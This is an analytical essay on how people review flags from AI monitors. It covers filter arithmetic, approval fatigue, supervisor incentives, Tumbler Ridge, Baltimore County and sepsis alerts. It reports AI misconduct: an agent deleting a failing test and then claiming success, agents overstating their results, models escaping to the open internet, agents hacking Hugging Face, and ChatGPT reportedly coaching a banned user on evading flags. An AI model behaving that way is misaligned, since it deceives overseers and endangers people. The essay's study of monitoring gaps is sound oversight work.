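Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in a week, and 100 of those tasks involve misconduct (the numbers are invented). The monitor catches 90% of the misconduct and also flags about 1% of the harmless tasks. The filter then keeps 80% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real problems | Harmless tasks | Share that are real problems |
|---|---|---|---|
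| All tasks | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,910 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the filter | 72 | 198 | 27% |

The filter makes reviewers far more productive, because more than a quarter of the cases they see are now real problems. But only 72% of the real problems reach them (0.9 × 0.8), and that assumes the monitor scans every task. If it scanned a quarter of tasks, 18% of the real problems would reach reviewers, and if it scanned 0.2%, about one in 700 would reach them.

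If each of the 270 remaining cases takes 20 minutes, the reviewers need 90 hours a week. A team with 60 hours can review 180 cases, so the backlog grows by 90 a week. After ten weeks, 900 cases are waiting, and a new case at the end of the queue will wait five weeks. If the team instead picks 180 of each week's cases at random and drops the rest, it will review 48 of the 72 real problems.

A stricter filter could do better, just as a stricter warning threshold can. A filter that kept 60% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would pass on 54 real problems and 99 false alarms, which would take 51 hours to review. The team would see six more real problems each week than with the earlier filter, even though the stricter one discards 18 more of them. A looser filter would do at least as well if it ranked its cases accurately, because the team could start with those most likely to be real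 problems.

A sudden incident could overwhelm even a team that normally keeps up. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. That is probably too pessimistic, because 50 is the number of cases people review now, and they may be able to review more. One incident may also produce thousands of flags with the same cause, which a reviewer could deal with together.

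### What the reviewer sees

The filter dismisses most flags before a supervisor can judge them. For the rest, an AI summary influences what the supervisor notices, and both the summary and any severity label influence how the supervisor interprets an ambiguous log.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short summary of this kind. After each response to a user, Claude assesses the conversation and reports the type of harm involved, if any, a priority score for human review, and a one-sentence explanation. The method is meant to catch users who misuse Claude, but people reviewing agents could easily receive the same kind of summary.

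With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it adds to those methods.

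A summary can also repeat an agent's misleading account of its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. If a summary relied on the agent's closing message, the reviewer would have no reason to look for the missing test.

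Reviewers often cannot read the full transcript. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation of AI agents that produced almost 13 million tokens, the pieces of text that models process. One person reading at a normal speed would need about four months of full-time work to get through it. Their software turns such a transcript into a report with a timeline whose labels link to the passages behind them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which released the software, warns in its post on *Transect* (2026) that AI judgements about transcripts can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to check those passages.

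Links let reviewers check, but don't ensure that they do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Outsiders have tested some of the companies' monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who receive the flags.

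### Sampling the discarded flags

Reviewers can't tell from the cases they receive how many real problems the filter discarded. In the worked example, 27% of the forwarded cases were real. A filter that kept only 20% of the true flags could produce the same percentage if it also removed more of the false ones. To find out how many real problems the filter misses, someone has to read a random sample of the flags it discarded.

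That sample may need to be large. The filter in the example discards 9,730 flags a week, of which 18 are true. A random sample of 300 would contain no true flags about 57% of the time, and an auditor who read it could then conclude that the filter was safe, although it was discarding a fifth of the true flags.

A result of zero sets an upper limit on the loss. If *n* randomly chosen flags contain no real problems, the 95% upper limit for the share of real problems among all the discarded flags is about

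3 / *n*.

For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%. If Anthropic's system discarded nearly all of its 100,000 weekly flags, as many as 1,000 of them could be real. Lowering the limit to 100 a week would require a sample of 3,000 flags with no real ones among them. The system may also combine many flags in one summary, so some flags that nobody reads individually may not be discarded.

An auditor can learn more in the same number of hours by sampling some flags more heavily than others. Suppose half of the 18 discarded problems in the example are among the 500 discarded flags with the highest scores. Reading 250 of those 500 would find four or five real problems on average. The auditor would double that number to estimate the total for the group, then add an estimate from a smaller random sample of the other flags. The second sample matters because a filter may give its worst mistakes a low score.

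Reviewers shouldn't know which flags the filter discarded. If they do, they may expect to find nothing in them and read less carefully. Mixing discarded flags into the normal queue, without showing the filter's verdict, would avoid this. It would also let the company compare how reviewers judge forwarded and discarded flags under the same conditions.

Sampling discarded flags doesn't reveal problems that the monitor never flagged. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar concerns incidents during the company's security evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

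*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wider search identified four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. A modest random sample would probably have missed such rare cases. The automated search found them, but only after another company's disclosure gave people a reason to look.

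OpenAI narrows such searches before anyone knows what is wrong by having AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. But a company can't tell from a sample of unhappy conversations how common violations are overall, and it would learn little about agents that work for hours without a user present.

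### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Permission prompts usually reach the user unfiltered. Before an action such as deleting a file, a coding agent asks the user for approval and can't continue until the user answers. The prompt can therefore prevent harm that a later review could only discover. However, many users see a long series of harmless requests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It points out that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. They may also need to remember the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the likely effects of the next one. The paper gives good reasons to expect approval fatigue, but it is a position paper with no new experiment and doesn't measure how common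 the problem is.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, just as the high dismissal rate in Seoul was weak evidence of poor judgement. If two of an agent's 200 requests are harmful, a developer who never refuses approves 100% of them, and one who refuses only the harmful two approves 99%. An organisation would learn more from the share of harmful requests that developers refuse.

People often go along with an agent's preference on harder questions. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial of research decisions in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often participants would have chosen it without the agent's influence, so the size of the effect is unclear.

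Users also have a reason to answer quickly. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so a developer who reads every request carefully may hold up several agents. Asking less often could help if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. A developer can forbid certain actions in advance, or let an AI classifier approve routine actions and block risky ones. But a classifier stops only what somebody has defined as risky, and OpenAI warns that its own classifier "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

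### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they keep coding agents under control. The researchers found the developers through professional contacts and referrals. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, on separate teams. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered what developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

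Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and divided large tasks into pieces they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Those who noticed trouble often relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run, and sometimes found it easier to restart the agent than to correct it.

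Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work, for which developers had four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests may be poor, or the agent may have removed one |
| Skim the code, explanations and summaries | A small but serious error may escape notice |
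| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Developers reviewed code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The agent's code was harder to review than their own, and after each correction they might have to review everything again because the agent could have changed other parts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts developers took as necessary adaptations, not laziness.

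The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let a serious error through, because the researchers recorded what developers said about their work and didn't test the work itself. The agents were also 2025 models doing fairly small tasks. Mitchell and colleagues use the study as evidence that oversight is deteriorating, but Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. The study suggests that an AI-raised warning would be most useful when it corrects a shortcut the developer is probably about to take. An example is "All tests pass, but the agent deleted one of them."

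### How much review to automate

The first argument for more automated review is the amount of material. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators used AI to analyse them, at a cost of about $400,000. People could not have read that much in time to produce a useful report.

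Automated review can also act before a person could, as Anthropic's classifier does when it blocks an attempted escape, and it lets the available people spend their time on harder cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Requiring a person to approve every change would slow the work further, and reviewers might just approve changes they hadn't read.

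The first argument against using AI to select flags is that AI systems can make the same mistakes as each other, as the agents that all accepted the false claim of a flaw in OpenSSL did. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors can share blind spots with the agents they check. METR's investigators had similar doubts about whether their AI assistants were accurately describing the other agents' behaviour.

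Automated review may also become less reliable as models improve. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The UK's AI Security Institute had tracked these properties in its tests of new models. A filter that passed an audit in spring may therefore discard more true flags by autumn, even if nobody has changed it.

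Another objection to preselection is that reviewers who see only 50 chosen cases a week may gradually lose their sense of what ordinary agent behaviour looks like. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, leaving them less prepared to take over. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their expertise in the work they oversee.

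People can't read 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, so these objections are better reasons to check automated review than to abandon it. A company could let software block dangerous actions and sort the remaining flags, but reserve some reviewer time for flags the software discarded. If the team in the worked example set aside six of its 60 hours, it could read 18 discarded flags a week, or more than 900 a year. If the team chose them all at random, fewer than two a year would be real problems on average, so it should choose some by score as well. The harmless ones would still give reviewers regular practice with ordinary cases.

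## Deciding who may act, and what acting costs them

OpenAI's reviewers read the flag on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack and took it seriously enough to ban the user, but nobody called the police. Even after reviewers believed the flag, someone had to decide separately whether the account was also a police matter. Neither a bad filter nor a shortage of reviewers explains why no call was made.

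### Tumbler Ridge: a warning that people believed

The user opened a second ChatGPT account after the June 2025 ban. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then shot dead five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and died by suicide. Vennavally-Rao (2026) gives these facts, and later reporting on the contents of both accounts, in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

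The dispute is about who made the June decision, and why. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes lawsuits that go further. They allege that a safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. They also allege that the company put its reputation ahead of the threat.

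OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the company's investigators report to him. He also rejected the charge that the people who make these decisions don't prioritise safety. In the quoted statement, he doesn't say who made the decision.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI detected the account, banned it after human review and did not tell the police | Acknowledged by OpenAI |
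| The shooter later used a second account | Established |
| Some safety staff wanted to alert the police | Reported by The Wall Street Journal |
| Leaders vetoed a safety team's recommendation | Alleged in the lawsuits |
| Lehane controlled the decision | Alleged in the lawsuits, denied by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT advised the user on how to avoid further flags | Reported by Mother Jones, whose journalist read large parts of the chats |
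| OpenAI's systems flagged the second account | Unknown |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised to the town in a public letter for failing to report the account. The company says it now detects repeat offenders better and would report the first account to the police under its current referral rules.

Families and victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia then filed its own suit in California. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province that history. No court has settled the allegations about the veto.

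A log of the June decision would show that OpenAI acted on the flag, but the ban only closed the account and did nothing about the person using it. According to the Mother Jones report, the user told ChatGPT from the second account what had happened to the first, and the chatbot explained why the system had flagged it and suggested presenting violent material as fiction. If that is right, the company's response may have made the danger harder to detect. An organisation that lists the actions its reviewers can take should check whether each one reduces the risk or only hides it.

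### Would a call have been enough?

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the federal police, could have prevented the shooting (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call could have done so, but a referral passes the warning to another supervisor, who also has to believe it, decide to act and choose something that works. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the police act on half of such referrals and their action prevents the attack in half of those cases. A call then has a 25% chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise happen.

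A 25% chance of saving eight lives easily justifies one phone call. Setting a rule for when to call is harder, because in June 2025 nobody knew which banned user would kill. Suppose a company bans 2,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of those users would go on to attack someone. At the same 25% chance, referring all 2,000 would prevent one attack every two years on average. In that time the police would receive about 4,000 names, nearly all of them people who would never have hurt anybody.

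Many people would accept that trade if a referral led to a quiet check of police records, but fewer would if each one brought armed officers to the door. The company can't choose a sensible standard for referral without some idea of what the police will do with the name.

A standard also looks better when people test it only on the case that went wrong. OpenAI says it would report the first account today, which shows that the new rule would have caught that user. To judge the rule, the company would also need to apply it to a sample of old bans and count the harmless users it would have reported.

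### Baltimore County: a cancelled warning that police acted on

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert, the AI system that scans footage from Baltimore County's school cameras for guns, sent an alert from Kenwood High School. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct.

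Officers reached the school at 7:23 and drew their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of crisps. They were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, according to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools. By then, nothing in the report showed that the "weapon" was an unconfirmed AI detection.

Authority was clear on paper. Trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated alert goes to the police. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The safety staff made the right decision quickly.

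The state's inspector general for education investigated why that wasn't enough. According to the Baltimore Banner, the resulting report found that five people in the school system and ten in the police department had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The report notes that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the grounds.

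So the cancellation stopped only the response inside Omnilert. A principal with a phone could start a second response by another route, and the people with authority to cancel did not know that this had happened. The danger described earlier was that each of many recipients would leave the alarm to somebody else, but here one of them acted when they should not have.

It is hard to blame the principal much for calling a police officer after seeing what might be a gun and failing to reach the safety office. Knowing the system better might have helped. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A principal who knew this would have expected a cancellation and looked for it. School officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the officials had no attendance records to prove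 it.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November.

The app looks the most promising of these, provided it shows an alert's current status. A principal who opened the 7:04 alert at 7:15 would then see "cancelled at 7:06" on the same screen as the image. Training helps only if people remember it when they think a student may have a gun. Alerting fewer people means fewer who could make a mistaken call, but a principal needs to hear quickly about a real gun.

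The police could also ask whether the safety office has validated the alert before they describe it to officers as a person with a weapon. That check would have to take seconds, and officers should still go if nobody answers.

The inspector general found no sign that the software was biased. It had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software can't answer that, because the principal made the decision after the software flagged the student.

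A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where officers moved students and searched the building but found no weapon (WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*).

### What a supervisor stands to lose

The rule for answering a flag compared the cost of a check with the loss it averts. That rule assumed that a check on a true flag always averts the loss, and that the same people bear both costs. Neither is true of many supervisors. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *q* the chance that the supervisor's action would prevent the harm, *L* the part of the harm that matters to the supervisor, and *c* what the action costs the supervisor in time, money or standing. A supervisor who weighs only these things will act when

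*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a warning has a 40% chance of being true, the harm is 100 and acting costs 10. If the action would almost certainly work (*q* = 0.9), its expected benefit is 36 and the supervisor acts. If the supervisor can only write to another department that usually ignores such messages (*q* = 0.2), the expected benefit is 8, which is less than the cost, and the supervisor doesn't act. If *q* is 0.05, the expected benefit is only 5 even when the supervisor knows the warning is true, so more accurate or better-worded warnings would not help that supervisor.

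Research on managers fits both halves of this rule. Sherf and colleagues argue in *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* that managers ask for ideas and concerns less when they have little power to change anything, or when their position leads them to think mainly about the short term. A manager with little control has a low *q*, and one who will have moved to another job before the harm arrives has a low *L*, even though that manager still bears the cost of acting this quarter.

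In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Fast, Burris and Bartel attribute the same reluctance to ego threat. In their field study, managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked employees for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a follow-up experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable in a manager's role were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up and less willing to use the employee's suggestion, and defensiveness explained the link. This is the defence motive, and it adds to *c* because accepting the concern means admitting a failing.

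The two explanations call for different remedies. More authority should help a manager who can't act, but it may do little for one who feels threatened, and may make it easier for them to suppress the concern. When a manager feels threatened, it would be safer to send the warning to someone who didn't make the decision being criticized.

A manager's attachment to the team can also lead them to endorse more or less of what employees say. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why and How Manager Promotive and Preventive Psychological Ownership Influence Voice Endorsement*, distinguish two ways managers feel that a group is theirs. Promotive ownership centres on improving the group, and preventive ownership on protecting it. In a field study and a scenario experiment, managers with more promotive ownership were more open to change and endorsed more of what employees said, while those with more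 preventive ownership were less open and endorsed less.

The second link was stronger in groups whose members raised more concerns about possible harm. This is worrying for anyone designing warnings, because a protective manager might seem the ideal person to receive them. Perhaps such managers hear repeated concerns as an attack on what they are protecting.

All three papers study employees speaking up, not warnings from AI. An AI monitor may threaten a manager's ego less than a talented subordinate does, because it can't compete for the manager's job. But it also keeps a permanent record of what it told the manager, which may make it more threatening. An organisation can look for the effect in its own data by comparing how a supervisor responds to warnings about their own decisions and to equally well-supported warnings about other people's.

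### Agents that comment on people

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* provides the closest evidence on AI. It describes an agent that Google developers placed in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The agent read team chats and documents, filed bugs, and could message people without being asked. Researchers who had not built it interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

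The agent took one employee's sarcastic joke literally and wrote privately to object to the language and mood. This "freaked" a participant out. In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a shared channel to stop talking, and the agent replied privately that it would have preferred to hear this offline. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the team. The participant who described the episode thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour.

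The same kind of comment annoyed one team and pleased another. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews can't show which reaction is more common. One participant said people don't want to be "babysat" by an agent, and others thought of the agent as a talkative intern or a failing apprentice. Someone who ranks an agent below an intern will probably be reluctant to be seen obeying one.

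Some of the resistance was a fair response to bad warnings. The agent mistook differences between old and new versions of documents for contradictions and filled the documents with comments in which it demanded corrections, which took up many developers' time one morning. False alarms about a colleague's manners are worse in one respect, because the recipient can't check them against a log. Unlike a warning that an agent is about to delete real customers' accounts, a warning that a joke was hostile is about the person who has to judge it.

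The agent also misjudged who should act. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice president had the most formal authority on the team, but fixing bugs wasn't part of the job, and the tags only added noise. One participant compared the agent's position to that of an intern taking orders from nine people. Participants wanted agents to earn the freedom to act unprompted, and one suggested a code of conduct for them like the one for employees. For warnings, a sensible first version of that code would limit the agent to raising problems with the work and name the person who handles each kind of problem.

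### Liability for ignoring the AI

A supervisor who dismisses an AI-raised warning also leaves evidence that the warning existed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how such evidence affects a doctor's legal position by having mock jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had found the brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient, compared with about 56% when no AI was involved. The pattern was similar in the cancer case.

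The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but the versions differed in whether the problem had been pointed out. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, particularly in the brain-bleed case. This is reasonable, since overruling an alarm is a smaller failing when the alarm is usually wrong.

Does this push radiologists into defensive action, such as ordering a scan they think useless because the AI suggested it? The experiment recorded jurors' opinions, and no radiologist in it decided anything. But the incentive is easy to see. Suppose that a supervisor who dismisses a true warning faces an extra penalty *D*, which one who acts and fails does not. The supervisor now acts when

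*p* × (*qL* + *D*) > *c*.

In the example with a weak remedy (*q* = 0.2, *L* = 100, *c* = 10), a supervisor without liability acts only if the warning is more than 50% likely to be true. A penalty of 60 lowers that threshold to 12.5%, but doesn't make the action more useful to anyone. If most of the action's cost falls on somebody else, such as a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy, the supervisor's own *c* is smaller and the threshold falls further.

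Courts also see a misleading sample of dismissals. If a radiologist rejects 100 AI findings and 95 of them are false, any lawsuits will come from the other five patients. A jury that looks at one of those five cases may find the dismissal inexcusable, even if the radiologist's judgement across all 100 was very good.

There is still a case for liability, because it raises *L* for supervisors who would otherwise bear none of the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit may be the only thing that makes an indifferent manager read a warning. But it also pushes supervisors to act on every warning, true or false. A fairer standard would be whether the supervisor looked at the evidence available at the time and had a reason for the decision. A short written reason for each serious dismissal would help to show this, although a supervisor with 100 dismissals to explain will soon start reusing the same one.

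Liability for ignored flags can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's system flagged the account. A company that never scanned its users' chats would have had no flag to ignore. If companies were liable only for ignoring warnings, they could protect themselves most easily by using a worse monitor, so a duty to respond makes more sense alongside a duty to monitor.

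### Choices to settle before the first warning

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight that starts with giving named people the job, training them and fitting the role into the organisation. Overseers also need enough understanding to see when they must act and enough control to do so. Otherwise, they are responsible for preventing harm without having the power to prevent it. The framework comes from discussions among researchers in several fields rather than an experiment, but it helps explain both cases above.

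For the clean-up agent that asked to delete 1,200 customer accounts, 900 of which belonged to paying customers, the choices might look like this (the details are invented):

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The engineer on duty can refuse the deletion or limit it to test accounts. Only the database owner can approve deleting paying customers. |
| By when | Within an hour. The agent stays paused until someone answers. |
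| On what standard | Refuse if any account has made a payment in the past month and nobody can produce a written approval. |
| Who may cancel the warning | The database owner. Everyone who received the warning sees the cancellation in the same place. |
| Where a dismissed warning goes next | To the head of data protection, on the same day, if it concerns more than 100 paying customers. |

The person who decides should be able to do more than forward the message. In the deletion case, the engineer can stop the agent without anyone else's approval but needs it for the riskier option. This split makes stopping the agent faster than approving the riskier option, and it works because pausing a deletion harms almost nobody.

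A deadline is of little use without a rule for what happens when it passes. The agent can stay paused, because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Sending armed police by default could do serious harm and would be hard to reverse, but when there may be a gun, waiting may also lead to deaths. The better default in that case is to pass the unanswered alert to a second trained reviewer within a minute or two, and to send officers if that person can't answer either, telling them clearly that nobody has confirmed the weapon.

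A company should write down the standard before a hard case arrives, so that the decision doesn't depend on who argues best or who would be embarrassed. The standard should say how likely and how serious the harm must be, and which action each level calls for. A reviewer who can only ban a user or call the police has no suitable response to the cases in between. The company could also let reviewers consult a threat assessment specialist or watch more closely for new accounts by the same user.

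Cancellations need to be designed as carefully as warnings. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the warning, by the same route, and replace the original message. Baltimore County sent its cancellation as a second text, so the principal had two messages to attend to. Anyone who has already acted on the warning must also be able to tell the person cancelling it. If the principal's call to the police had appeared on the safety office's screen at 7:17, staff would have had about six minutes to tell the precinct that they had already cancelled the alert.

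### Appeals against a dismissal

If the claims in the lawsuits are true, OpenAI's safety team had no way to appeal after leaders rejected its recommendation. An appeal gets a dismissed warning reviewed again, but reviewing every dismissed warning takes a lot of time. Suppose supervisors receive 100 warnings, 20 of them true. They act on 15 true warnings and ten false ones, and dismiss the other 75, of which five are true. A second reviewer who reads all 75 will find one real problem for every 15 warnings.

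The organisation could limit appeals to cases where the possible harm is severe or where the first reviewers disagreed. If that leaves 12 cases, three of which are real problems, the second reviewer finds a real problem in one case out of four. The limit also means that two other real problems don't get a second review. Disagreement among reviewers is a particularly useful trigger because it takes no extra work to detect and usually means that the evidence deserved more time.

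The appeal should go to someone who doesn't answer to the person who dismissed the warning and won't bear the burden of the remedy. In a hospital, that could be a senior radiologist outside the team. Gaube and colleagues also separate the correction of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over weeks and change the system itself. One dismissed warning about a deletion should go to whoever corrects single outputs, but thirty dismissed warnings about the same agent call for systemic oversight, even if each dismissal was defensible.

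An AI system could trigger an appeal itself, but it should do so under a rule that the supervisor already knew about. Most participants in the study of AI bad behaviour objected when an AI, on its own initiative, reported information to someone above its user. If the rule sends every dismissed warning of a certain kind to a second reviewer, the AI has made no accusation, and the supervisor has less reason to treat it as an informer.

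### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act partly settles who has the authority to intervene in systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

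The word "authority" matters most here because it rules out an overseer who can only watch. But the Act is mainly about people correcting a machine, so it protects a supervisor's power to reject an AI's output. These two articles set no deadline for answering a warning and no way to appeal its dismissal. An organisation could comply with both articles and still leave a true warning with someone who has good reasons to ignore it.

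The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the consolidated text of the Act for the current dates. They can give a named person the power to act on a warning before the duties apply.

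## Measuring whether the right warnings are acted on

Once a named person has the power to act, an organisation still has to find out whether that person acts on the right warnings. The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of warnings that supervisors act on, because it comes straight from the log. But a supervisor with good judgement can have the same acceptance rate as one who guesses.

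### Two wards with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two hospital wards each receive 100 alerts, 20 of them true, and staff on each ward act on 40 (the numbers are invented).

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% |
| True alerts acted on | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alerts acted on | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Correct responses | 76% | 56% |

Staff on ward B do no better than if they had picked 40 alerts at random. They leave 12 sick patients without a response, compared with two on ward A.

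The share of correct responses ranks the two wards correctly, but a ward that dismissed all 100 alerts would score 80%, higher than either. Weighting errors by how serious they are fixes this. If missing a true alert is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, the weighted error total is 42 for ward A (2 × 10 + 22), 152 for ward B, and 200 for a ward that dismisses everything.

An auditor should therefore report the share of true warnings acted on and the share of false warnings acted on separately. Subtracting the second from the first gives a rough measure of selectivity, which is 62.5 percentage points for ward A and zero for ward B. This difference shouldn't replace the two figures, because a team that acts on 95% of true warnings and 35% of false ones has the same difference as a team that acts on 65% and 5%. The first team is better for sepsis, but the second may be better when acting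 on a warning means sending armed police.

Median response time can mislead because it usually covers only the warnings that somebody answered. A ward that answers five of 20 true alerts in two minutes each and ignores the rest looks faster than a ward that answers all 20 in ten minutes each. Measuring the share of all true warnings acted on before a deadline avoids this problem. The clock should start when the warning appears and stop when someone takes the step that deals with the problem, such as giving the first dose of antibiotics, not when someone clicks "acknowledge".

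The last measure is the outcome, such as whether the patient survived. Outcomes are slow to collect and depend on many things besides the warning, but the other measures can't show whether acting on the warning helped.

All of these measures need more cases than one ward is likely to have. With 20 true alerts per ward, the 95% interval for the response rate is about 70% to 97% in ward A and about 22% to 61% in ward B. These intervals are narrow enough to tell the two wards apart, but not to distinguish a 90% response rate from an 80% one.

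### Sepsis alerts and what clinicians did with them

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, became the standard example of a poor detector in wide use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It raised alerts in 18% of stays, with a PPV of 12%, and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

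Many of the true alerts added little. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. About one in 38 of all alerts, true or false, was for a patient whose treatment was late. An audit that counted responses to true alerts would also have credited the model for the other 660 patients.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, but 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. Doctors will accept most alerts that repeat what they have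 just concluded themselves, so a high acceptance rate does not show that the alerts helped.

The same commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this as much to alert fatigue and the extra work as to the model.

Epic has since replaced the model with version 2. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Version 2 performed better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. An acceptance rate that suits a site with a PPV of 26% could be far too high at a site with a PPV of 13%. The study did not measure whether patients did better.

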